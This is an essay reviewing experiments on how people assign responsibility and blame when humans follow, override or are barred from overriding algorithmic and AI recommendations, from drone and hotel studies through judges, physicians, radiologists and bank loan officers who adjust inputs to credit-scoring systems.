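More autonomy doesn't always make people behave better. Surveys of Israeli employees have linked autonomy at work to more unethical behaviour, and so have experiments in which American employees read real companies' policies on autonomy. These findings concern jobs in general, not decisions made with an algorithm. Perhaps freedom makes it easier to cheat for oneself, while restriction makes it easier to cheat for an employer with a clear conscience. An officer who can override freely might approve his cousin's bad application, whereas a restricted officer might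 turn down a deserving applicant without feeling guilty. A bank that wants to prevent both will have to consider what its officers gain from each decision as well as how much freedom they have.

### From six buttons to one

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, software restricted the participants' choices. The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. In every flight a problem arose, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. A simulated AI then left six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group, and greyed out any others as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

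For the first nine flights, the AI was perfectly accurate, so the correct action was always among the remaining options. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure regardless of skill. They then rated how responsible they, the AI, and its developer were for it.

Participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the latter three groups did not differ significantly. The one-action group also made more accurate decisions than the others over the first nine flights, but participants with two actions were no more accurate than those with six.

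Faas and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants on a measure and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Its result, H, is larger when the groups differ more. With four groups and 274 people, (H − 3) / 270 roughly estimates the share of variation in ranks associated with the number of available actions.

| Measure | H | Share of variation (calculated from H) |
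|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first nine flights | 128.88 | 47% |
| Own moral responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own causal role | 58.58 | 21% |
| Time taken to decide | 28.79 | 10% |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 6% |
| The AI's moral responsibility | 11.35 | 3% |

The number of available actions affected participants' sense of having caused the crash much more than their sense of having understood it. This makes sense because everyone saw the same videos and sensor readings. Of the two classic conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, the restriction mainly reduced control.

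The paper is inconsistent about the last row. The abstract reports that judgements about the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant effect (p < .01) and a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The effect is small, which may be why the abstract leaves it out. The results section also describes the ratings as having "varied more" in the one-action group, without making clear whether they were higher or lower.

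The drone experiment is good evidence that people feel less responsible when they have no choice, but not that they transfer the responsibility to the machine. Jolly and colleagues did find such a transfer in their hotel study. One difference is that a manager had told the hotel staff to rely on the system, while the drone's overseers had only a screen with grey buttons. People may need an authority to shift responsibility onto.

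### A threshold or a slope

The drone results suggest a threshold. People felt about equally responsible with six options and with two, but much less responsible with one. If the same were true of lending, a bank could remove most of a loan officer's options without making the officer feel less responsible, as long as it left two.

However, the AI in the experiment removed the worst options first. Someone who would never have flown the drone into a storm loses nothing when that option is removed. Removing four bad options didn't detectably improve participants' accuracy, which suggests that they had not often been choosing those options. A bank that stops its officers from lending the caterer ten times what she asked for limits them in the same harmless way. If it stopped them from approving her with a guarantor, a sensible compromise that an officer might want, they might well feel less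 responsible even while they still had more than one option.

The experiment could also have missed a small drop between six actions and four, because Faas and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect across the four groups.

The hotel study gives another reason for doubt, because Jolly's restricted participants felt less responsible than the others even though they still had a real choice on every dilemma. The number of options on the screen is therefore not enough to predict how responsible someone will feel. What the employer tells people about those options seems to matter too. If a bank's training course teaches officers that the model's judgment is better than theirs, they may feel more like people with only one option, even when the screen gives them two.

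Neither experiment tested soft limits such as a written reason or a supervisor's signature. Under the blame formula, responsibility should fall gradually as overriding becomes harder, but people's feelings may not match this. An experimenter could test this by having different groups of officers fill in no form, a short form or a very long form to override, and then asking them about the same wrongful refusal.

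After each decision in the drone task, participants answered three open questions about why they had made it, as they might in a workplace with a reporting rule. Their answers showed that they had stayed engaged. Having to explain their decisions may have kept all four groups more careful than people who only press buttons, and perhaps made them feel more responsible. A real overseer who doesn't have to explain each decision might feel less responsible, even with six options.

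### Choices in name only

If people feel responsible as long as they have a second option, an organisation can exploit this by giving them a worthless one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such *pseudo-choices*. For example, a bank could let its officer choose between declining the caterer and approving her on terms that would get him dismissed. The bank could then claim that a human had made the decision, and the officer might believe it too.

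Every participant in the experiment, including those with only one action, could reject all the actions, but this was a pseudo-choice because rejecting them did nothing to save the drone. The one-action group rejected them all 22 times in about 700 decisions, and the groups with two, four and six actions did so 11, 6 and 11 times. These counts add up to 50, although the paper's discussion gives a total of 44, and either total is below 2 per cent of all decisions. The one-action group felt less responsible than the others despite having this option, so people seem to recognise when a choice obviously makes no difference.

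People are less likely to recognize a false choice when it looks real. On the tenth flight, participants with six actions had no more power to prevent the crash than participants with one, because all six actions led to it. They still felt considerably more responsible. The mistake was understandable, because they had been able to avoid a crash using the same screen on the previous nine flights. But an interface can therefore make people feel responsible for something they could not have prevented. An officer in that position would be in a moral crumple zone and would believe that he deserved the blame.

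Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and that it should not satisfy requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Their argument doesn't depend on whether overseers feel responsible. A bank's officers could all take full responsibility for their refusals and still work under a review process in which nobody can help the caterer.

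Decisions improved only in the group that had no real choice. Its members could do little except accept the AI's suggestion, and the AI was never wrong in those nine flights. Their high accuracy was therefore the AI's accuracy, apart from the few occasions when they rejected the action or ran out of time, so the result poses less of a dilemma than it seems to. Credit scores are imperfect, and if the bank's model is wrong about the caterer, an officer with only one button will turn its mistake into the bank's decision every time. The experiment doesn't show how often officers with a real choice would catch such mistakes, or how many good recommendations they would wrongly reject.

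Whether to require human oversight is a real dilemma when a machine is better than any human overseer. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require oversight at all if the overseer adds nothing to the decision and has no meaningful responsibility for it. Removing the overseer would at least make it harder to blame a person for the machine's decisions.

### Sharing blame with an AI colleague

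People who work with an AI don't always deflect responsibility. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments about pairs of colleagues processing bank loans. In some scenarios both colleagues were human, and in others one was an AI. Something then went wrong, and it was unclear which of the two had caused it. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100. Some imagined themselves as that human, and others judged someone else.

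| People | Whom participants judged | What went wrong | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Themselves | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | Someone else | Falsification and irresponsible lending | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| (same study) | Someone else | A filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Themselves | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Themselves | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
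| (same study) | Someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the colleague was an AI. They did this even when it meant taking more responsibility themselves, and even though nothing in the scenario showed that they had made the mistake. The effect was small in the first experiment and medium-sized in most of the others.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the result by *perceived autonomy*, or how freely an agent seems to choose its actions. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they attribute the faulty judgement to the human. The second experiment supported this explanation. The later experiments tested two other explanations, that people feel threatened by AI at work and that they think machines lack a mind, but neither accounted for the effect.

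This explanation makes the results easier to reconcile with those from the hotel and drone studies. In all three cases, people assigned less responsibility to whoever seemed less free, which was the AI in the loan teams and the human in the other two. An officer who sees the model as a tool that calculates what the bank specified will probably feel that the decision is his. If the bank forbids overrides, he becomes the one who merely carries out instructions. No study has yet given people an AI colleague and varied how far they may overrule it.

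The loan-team results are also compatible with the idea that people hide behind algorithms, because they compare working with an AI to working with a human colleague, who can share the blame, and not to working alone. Suppose an officer would rate his responsibility for choosing the caterer at 80 if he decided alone, 56 if he worked with an AI, and 45 if he worked with another officer. He would feel more responsible with the AI than with the other officer, but still much less responsible than if he had decided alone.

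The participants only imagined making a mistake with a loan, so they had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility for it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so readers can't check whether the published analyses are the ones they planned. But the pattern recurred in four samples, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

### Excuses, credit and the feeling of control

Most of these experiments were about harm, and people may think about responsibility differently when things go well. Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice*, describe earlier research in which people who followed algorithmic advice tended to claim more responsibility for successes and shift blame for failures.

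This suggests a test for telling excuses from accurate perceptions. An officer who had no choice should disclaim responsibility both for wrongly refusing the caterer and for a refusal that saved the bank money. If he blames the system for the first but accepts a bonus for the second, he is making excuses. Participants in the drone experiment were asked about a crash, so its results can't be used to test the one-action group this way. However, self-serving excuses alone wouldn't explain those results, because the groups with more actions had also crashed and had the same motive to deny responsibility.

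People can also choose the ratings that sound best. Psychologists sometimes use an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing something through one's own action. Participants press a key, hear a tone shortly afterwards and estimate the time between the two. They tend to perceive the interval as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily. This measure is attractive for research on orders and override limits because few participants would think to exaggerate a time interval to look innocent. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, an article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, discusses how AI-augmented systems may affect how people perceive their own agency.

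Even a perfect measure of this kind would capture only the officer's experience of pressing "decline", while the caterer cares about who is responsible for refusing her. The officer may experience the action vividly and still believe that the bank refused her, or he may press the button on autopilot and feel terrible about it afterward. Researchers would have to collect time estimates and ratings from the same people to know how closely the experience of acting and the feeling of responsibility are connected in this kind of work.

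### Evidence from people who do the job

The participants in the hotel and drone experiments were playing a role. Westover's preprint appears to fill this gap by covering people who use algorithms in finance, healthcare and criminal justice. It combines a survey of 187 professionals, 42 interviews and an experiment with 134 people who read short scenarios. Westover reports that professionals who perceived more autonomy were more morally engaged. He also claims that algorithms create "ethical buffer zones" in which responsibility disappears, and that they can reduce ethical accountability by 32 per cent even when people make the final decision.

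These claims fit the results from the hotel but add little evidence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its survey measured autonomy and moral engagement by asking the same people to agree or disagree with similar statements. One autonomy item was about having significant freedom in using the system's recommendations, and one moral engagement item was about feeling personally responsible for the outcomes. People who are content with their work might agree with both. Seniority could also produce the link, because a judge has more freedom and more responsibility than a junior probation officer.

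The comparison between sectors is even weaker, because the criminal justice group had only 47 people and included judges, attorneys and probation officers, who have very different powers to depart from a recommendation. Only about a third of those invited took the survey, and people with strong feelings about algorithms may have been more likely to respond.

Westover also reports that it was effective to make people reason before they see a recommendation and to state explicitly who is responsible. Both are sensible ideas that a bank might want to try, but the checks on the experiment don't cover them. The checks cover three factors that differed between scenarios: how constrained the person was, how transparent the algorithm was and whether the outcome was good or bad.

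### When people could correct the machine and don't

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) gives organisations a reason to be cautious about removing override limits and trusting people to correct bad recommendations, which the hotel experiment might seem to support. The paper reports online experiments on unethical decisions in which either a human made the decision and a machine could correct it, or the machine decided and the human could correct it.

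People who could override the machine's bad decisions tended to let them stand and benefit from them, so the power to override did little to help the victims. Suppose the bank's model recommends an unfairly high interest rate for the caterer, and her loan officer earns a commission on the interest. He can lower the rate, but he gains by leaving it alone, and he can tell himself that he didn't set it.

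The hotel's staff were similarly tempted, because cheating guests improved their performance figures. The two sets of experiments suggest that discretion protects customers only if the decision-maker has some reason to use it for their benefit. Requiring officers to explain why they depart from the model may even discourage them from using their discretion to help customers, because an officer who keeps the model's rate for the caterer doesn't have to explain anything.

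Krügel and colleagues favour the opposite order, in which the human decides first and the machine acts as the corrective. In that arrangement, their participants made similar decisions whether the corrective was a machine or another human. At the bank, the officer would read the caterer's file and decide to approve her before seeing the model's score, so he could no longer say that he had merely gone along with the computer.

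Whether he would really be making the decision depends on what the software can do next. If it can only prompt him to review the decision, he remains free to approve the caterer. If it can cancel any approval below the cut-off, he faces a hard limit again, and she gets the same letter as before.

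## Whom observers blame when a recommendation is followed, overridden or binding

The caterer knows that the bank refused her, and perhaps that a computer scored her, but she never sees her loan officer's screen, so she doesn't know whether he could have approved her. Her former staff and a local reporter know even less. They will probably blame somebody anyway, and their opinion can damage the officer's reputation.

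The officer can be involved in a bad outcome in three ways. He may follow a wrong recommendation and refuse the caterer, who would have repaid the loan. He may override a correct recommendation to refuse her and grant a loan on which she defaults. Or he may refuse her because his screen showed no other option.

Researchers study such cases with *vignettes*, short stories written in several versions. Each participant usually reads one version, chosen at random, and then rates the people in it. If the versions differ only in whether a judge agreed with an algorithm, that difference must have caused any reliable gap in average blame. Most of these experiments vary whether the human agrees, but always leave the human free to disagree. Hardly any vary that freedom, so there is much less evidence about officers who can only accept a recommendation than about officers who have a choice.

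### Judges who agree or disagree with an algorithm

Many legal scholars and ethicists expect algorithms to protect the people who follow them from blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits another crime, the judge can cite the algorithm's advice if it favored release, and critics can cite it if it didn't. If these scholars are right, observers will blame a judge less for following a wrong recommendation than for making the same mistake without an algorithm, and more for overriding a correct one.

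*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested both predictions in preregistered survey experiments with Americans. Participants read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver later kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version, the judge receives no advice. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

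The 2,765 participants in the first experiment blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. Following the algorithm therefore did not shield the judge from blame. Participants also blamed a judge who had overridden the algorithm about 6 per cent more than one who had decided alone. This does not clearly support the prediction about overrides, because the figure did not differ significantly from the one for following the algorithm, or from the result when the judge rejected a probation officer's advice. Participants seemed to blame a judge slightly more for a wrong decision made after receiving any kind of advice than for one made alone.

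These effects were small, and the judge's use of advice did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Ozer and colleagues conclude that neither prediction has any support.

Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Someone who hopes to reduce their own blame by citing an algorithm may find that observers blame both them and the algorithm.

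Participants disagreed somewhat, which the averages do not show. In the second experiment, which measured trust in experts in general, the most trusting participants blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about 33 per cent more than the least trusting did. But only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed this judge more than one who had decided alone. Most participants seem to have found it acceptable for a judge to reject an algorithm's advice, even though the advice was right and a pedestrian died.

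The other exception concerned judges who followed the algorithm. Some participants thought such a judge had abdicated by letting the algorithm's judgement replace their own, and these participants assigned more blame. Participants often commented that judges should think for themselves, and one gave the reason that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that the belief that the judge had abdicated accounted for about 66 per cent of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm. The estimate is shaky because that effect was not significant in that experiment and participants gave their views on the judge's role after reading about the death.

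An override limit might change whom people blame for leaving a judgement to an algorithm. Every judge in these stories was free to ignore the algorithm, so following it could look like laziness. If a statute had required the judge to follow it, the legislature would have made that choice, and participants might have blamed the legislature. The experiments did not test this.

### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

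Observers have judged doctors more harshly for overriding AI recommendations than for following them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to assess a physician as jurors might. In the scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician gives either the recommended dose or the other one, and the patient is harmed. The 1,356 people in the analysis rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

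Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| Did the physician follow the AI? | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Yes | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
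| No | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| No | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 data, following the AI raised the physician's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A physician who gave five times the standard dose because the AI recommended it therefore seemed more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. Legal scholars had expected the reverse, because malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who do what other doctors do.

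Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the four situations rank in the same order as before. But the benefit of following the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of what it had been, and accepting and rejecting advice to give the nonstandard dose no longer differed significantly. The question had changed a little and the two studies excluded different shares of their participants, so the drop doesn't prove a change in attitudes, though Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI in those three years.

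They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The physicians were more lenient than the public. They rated a colleague who accepted nonstandard advice about as highly as one who accepted standard advice, and gave their lowest average rating, 5.31, to one who rejected advice to give a standard dose. An expert witness may be more lenient than a juror, but still judge a doctor most harshly for departing from both the AI and normal practice.

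The two studies show that accepting an AI's advice is usually safer for the physician than rejecting it, or at least no riskier. Neither study included a physician who had no AI, so they don't show whether having an AI leaves physicians better off.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Radiology offers a cleaner test of overriding, because a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9 per cent held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed if the AI had flagged it, and 50.0 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. The same pattern appears in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses,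 who's at fault?*, a report from the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, which doesn't share AZmed's commercial interest.

Some participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. This reduced the share who held the radiologist liable for overriding the AI from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, about the same as when the AI had missed the bleed. Participants may have found it easier to forgive someone for ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time.

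A bank would struggle to give its loan officers the same protection, because it can only estimate the equivalent figure, which is the share of applicants recommended for refusal who would have repaid their loans. If the officer approves the caterer and she defaults, his critics will know that the model was right about her, but not how often it is wrong about similar applicants.

The same team then tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which was published in March 2026 and reused the brain bleed story. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found it normal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist also read it before seeing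 the AI's result. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice.

With about 140 people per version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. Even an 11-point difference would matter to a hospital deciding whether to settle a claim. The radiologist who read the scan twice was just as wrong and had ignored the same correct warning, so participants apparently gave credit for the extra care or for having formed an opinion without the machine. As AJMC (2026), a managed-care news site, points out, it is still unknown whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

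This result is encouraging for soft limits, although the researchers didn't test one. A written reason for an override could help the loan officer as the first reading helped the radiologist, by showing observers that he had studied the caterer's file before he overrode the score. It could also hurt him if she defaults and the reason then looks foolish. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such verdicts push radiologists to agree with the AI even when they have doubts.

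### Why judges and doctors may fare differently

Observers punished doctors but not judges for overriding the algorithm. In all these stories, the advice turned out to be right when someone overrode it, so whether the advice was right can't explain the difference. A small sample can't explain it either, because Ozer and colleagues had about 400 people per version in their first experiment, more than Tobia's team had.

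The medical and judicial studies used different questions, though. Participants in the medical studies were asked whether the physician had acted reasonably or met a duty of care, which usually depends on what other competent physicians would do. If a hospital routinely uses an AI system, the system's advice is some evidence of good practice. Tobia and colleagues found that participants also thought most physicians were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation than to reject it. Participants in the judicial studies were asked only how much blame the judge deserved, with no professional standard for comparison.

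People also expect different things from doctors and judges, so following advice can look careful in a doctor but lazy in a judge. Patients want the right diagnosis and may not mind much whether a person or a machine finds it. A judge's authority is personal, and some of the participants who blamed the judge for agreeing with an algorithm made this point.

The cases also differ in what a bad outcome proves about the decision. A bleed that the AI flagged was already on the scan when the radiologist read it. A fatal accident months after a sentence doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen it, because the score gave only a probability and the driver still had to decide to drink and drive. The driver is also an obvious person to blame for the accident, whereas nobody caused the patient's bleed.

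No one has tested these explanations directly. A researcher could do so by asking the same participants to judge both blame and reasonableness in both professions. Until then, it is hard to predict which pattern loan officers would face. A default is like a new crime in that it was predicted and then happened, and the borrower shares the blame. But banks have written standards, and an officer who ignored one would look more like the doctor who gave an unusual dose against advice.

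### Advisers, bias and shared responsibility

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) conflicts with the finding that algorithms don't shield anyone from responsibility. In its experiments on racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare, participants held a biased human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision. Responsibility fell to about the same level as when a human adviser had contributed.

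The judicial experiments also found that an algorithm had much the same effect as a human adviser, but the two projects differ on whether advice of either kind reduces blame. This may be because observers who suspect racism want to know whose prejudice was responsible, and a biased algorithm partly clears the human, whereas a judge who released a man who later killed someone has no prejudice to explain away. MIT's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered work. If the effect is real, public anger might do less to discourage discrimination when a biased algorithm is involved.

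By contrast, observers in the loan-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues held a human more responsible when their colleague was an AI than when it was another human. Nobody in those experiments could tell which colleague had made the mistake, whereas in the MIT scenarios the human made the decision and the AI only contributed to it. People may blame whoever had the most freedom to choose when they don't know who erred, but accept advice as a partial excuse when they do know.

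Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, examined the adviser's responsibility rather than the judge's. They used 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, scored by the risk tool COMPAS, and told 200 participants that either an AI program or a human adviser had recommended granting or denying bail. The judge always followed the advice. Participants blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree, although they thought the humans had more authority and skill. Above all, participants wanted both kinds of adviser to justify their advice.

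Participants assigned more blame when the defendant got bail than when he stayed in jail, and judges may notice this imbalance. Loan officers face a similar one, because their bad approvals leave a record but their bad refusals don't. The experiment can't show whether the advice protected the judge from blame, because participants did not rate the judge.

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports an LMU Munich study of how people judge drivers who rely on an assistant. Participants saw an AI assistant as partly responsible for the outcome, unlike a device without AI, even though they regarded the assistant as a mere tool. They credited it for good outcomes more often than they blamed it for bad ones. Whether it communicated by voice or touch made no significant difference.

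Results about driving may not carry over to professional decisions. A driver has seconds to react and is responsible mostly for their own car, whereas a loan officer can spend a morning on a file, works under rules written by others, and has colleagues whose practice sets a standard. The drivers in this study were also free to ignore the assistant, so the study belongs with the research on advice and is little evidence about people who can't override a machine.

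### When nobody could override

If observers apply the blame formula, they should excuse an officer who could only press "decline" and blame the bank that built his screen. But if they blame whoever is closest to the harm, the officer will become a moral crumple zone, held responsible for a decision he did not control.

In several experiments, the algorithm decides alone, as it does when a bank issues an automatic refusal. In a second study, Lima and colleagues described a court that alternated between human judges and an AI program that decided bail by itself. Participants blamed the program about as much as the judges, but praised the judges more when decisions turned out well. Lima and colleagues did not ask participants about the court that had chosen to use the program.

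In one story from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a technology firm's AI system rejects a woman's job application. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman. Participants blamed the firm and the system's developer more when the explanation was sexist, but they did not blame the system itself more. Saying that she lacked experience made no difference to how much they blamed any of the three.

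In another story, a hospital's AI system classifies Taylor as non-urgent, although she has typical symptoms of a heart attack. She waits eight hours and then either gets medication or dies. Her death increased the blame on the hospital more than on the developer or the system. It accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in participants' blame for the hospital and about 2 per cent for each of the others. Discrimination mattered more for the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that blame partly depends on control, since developers determine what explanations a system gives and the hospital decides whether to use it on patients.

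A bank that declines applicants automatically should therefore expect people to blame it. The bank could have an officer press the button and sign the letter, but none of these stories includes such a person. They therefore don't show whether people would have blamed the firm or the hospital less if an employee had carried out the machine's decision.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, come closest to testing how limits on overriding a recommendation affect blame. Their 300 participants read about a legal decision that had gone wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. A human reviewer approved the decision in every version, but the versions differed in how much an AI system helped and how far the reviewer could change the result. Participants rated how responsible the reviewer and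 the AI system each were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| The reviewer's part in the decision | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the evidence alone, while the AI searches and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Can inspect the evidence and revise or reject the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly checks for obvious procedural errors, then confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

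Observers held the reviewer less responsible as the reviewer's role shrank. About two thirds of the fall (1.12 of 1.69 points) came between the reviewer who worked alone and the one who could still reject the AI's recommendation, so a ban on overriding can't explain that part. The other 0.57 points came between the reviewer with real power and one who mostly confirmed the AI's recommendation, a change more like an override limit. But the AI also did more of the analysis in that last case, and Liu and Li acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

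The reviewer who did little more than confirm still scored 3.87, close to the middle of the scale, whereas the blame formula gives zero to someone with no alternative. Perhaps participants thought the reviewer could have refused to confirm or should have noticed the missing information. The rating also combined blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, and people may think someone who signs a decision has duties even if they don't deserve much blame.

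The total responsibility assigned to the reviewer and the AI was not fixed either. Their ratings add up to 7.55 in the first version and 8.63 in the last, so the AI's rating rose by more than the reviewer's fell.

These results need confirming. All the participants were between 18 and 35 and lived in one city, there is no record of a preregistered plan, and the surviving records give no reason why 18 of the 318 people recruited are missing from the analysis. The results also differ from those of the judicial experiments, where adding an algorithm's recommendation did not reduce blame at all. This may be because the legal decision involved a flawed analysis, which readers could blame on the AI if it had done the analysis, while the story about the drunk driver's judge included no such flaw.

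A cleaner experiment would keep the caterer's file, score and refusal the same, and vary only whether the officer's "approve" button worked and what participants knew about it. Participants in the existing studies learn from the story how much power the human had, whereas the caterer has only a letter with the officer's name on it. If she assumes that he could have approved her, a hard limit won't protect him from her anger, even if it gives him a good excuse.

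## Lending: how discretion moves from the decision to the inputs

A bank that takes away loan officers' power to approve loans controls only the last step of a credit decision. The officers still enter many of the figures that produce the score, and they may be able to change those figures.

### From application to decision

To start the caterer's application, her loan officer enters her income, costs, assets and debts. The software then adds information he can't change, such as her record with other lenders.

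The software then turns the data into a score. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes how a major European bank did this for consumer loans. Its ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and combined five parts: an external credit score, a score for characteristics such as age and sex, the customer's account history, any earlier loans with the bank, and a financial score. The officer's figures went mainly into the financial score.

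Next, the software compares the rating with the cut-off and recommends a yes or no, and it may also recommend an amount, an interest rate and a term. If the bank permits overrides, the officer can then depart from the recommendation. Later, someone may review the file, usually as part of a sample.

Lenders place their limits at different points in this process. A one-way limit or a rule about approval levels applies to the officer while the caterer is still waiting for an answer. A cap on the override rate works more slowly, because the bank has to count overrides across many files before it can tell whether there are too many. The count also depends on what the bank treats as an override. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article from a compliance vendor, includes changes to loan terms in its definition. A bank that counts only overrides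 of approvals and refusals would miss an officer who gives his friends a lower interest rate than the algorithm proposed.

### Why examiners ask about overrides

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination covers loans to small businesses (FDIC, *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations*, 2025), so it protects the caterer too.

An override without a recorded reason is a problem for the bank under this law because, if an officer approves one applicant and refuses another with the same score, the bank will struggle to show that the reason wasn't race. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007) told examiners to ask for the number of high-side and low-side overrides and for any guidance to employees about them. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) separately covered disparate treatment in applying a scoring system (staff treating similar people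 differently) and disparate impact (an algorithm that puts one group at a disadvantage). Overrides mostly raise concerns about disparate treatment.

Some bankers believe that examiners also use a threshold. In an undated answer to a reader, the trade site BankersOnline repeats "the word on the street" that examiners look for discrimination when overrides exceed 10 per cent, but adds that no such rule appears in the written procedures. This is hearsay, and the threshold would be a poor test because it ignores who receives the overrides. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants with similar files fall below the cut-off. A bank that approves 16 of the white applicants and 2 of the Black applicants has a low-side override rate of 9 per cent and passes, while a bank that approves 12 from each group has a rate of 12 per cent and fails.

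The 2007 and 2009 handbooks explain why supervisors took an interest in overrides, but they are not a guide to today's rules. The Office of Thrift Supervision no longer exists, and the FDIC revised its fair-lending chapter in August 2025.

### A second try at the score

At the bank in the 2013 study, officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's figures and ask for a new rating as often as they liked. Berg and his co-authors call each request for a rating a *scoring trial*. Their data cover 242,011 applications, which 5,634 officers put through 442,255 trials between May 2008 and June 2010.

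In one case, on 4 May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The system rejected it because the rating was 12, above the cut-off of 11. Eleven minutes later, the officer raised the income to €1,950, but the rating stayed at 12. The officer then lowered the debts to €10,000, which gave a rating of 11, but rejected this version manually. Entering debts of €19,000 brought the rating back to 12. Less than a minute later, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000, and the customer got the loan.

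Officers had a clear reason to do this. Their bonus, which could reach 25 per cent of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to them as improving its rating by one notch. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

In January 2009, the bank became worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, without lowering anyone's sales targets. The change is a good test of whether officers were trying to help applicants pass. Applicants with a first rating of 12 used to pass and now failed, so officers who were trying to help should have started working harder to improve these applicants' ratings.

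| First rating | Average trials, cut-off at 14 | Average trials, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

When the cut-off moved from between 14 and 15 to between 11 and 12, the jump in trials moved with it. Officers also ran fewer trials for applicants at 15, who had been one notch from passing and were now four notches away.

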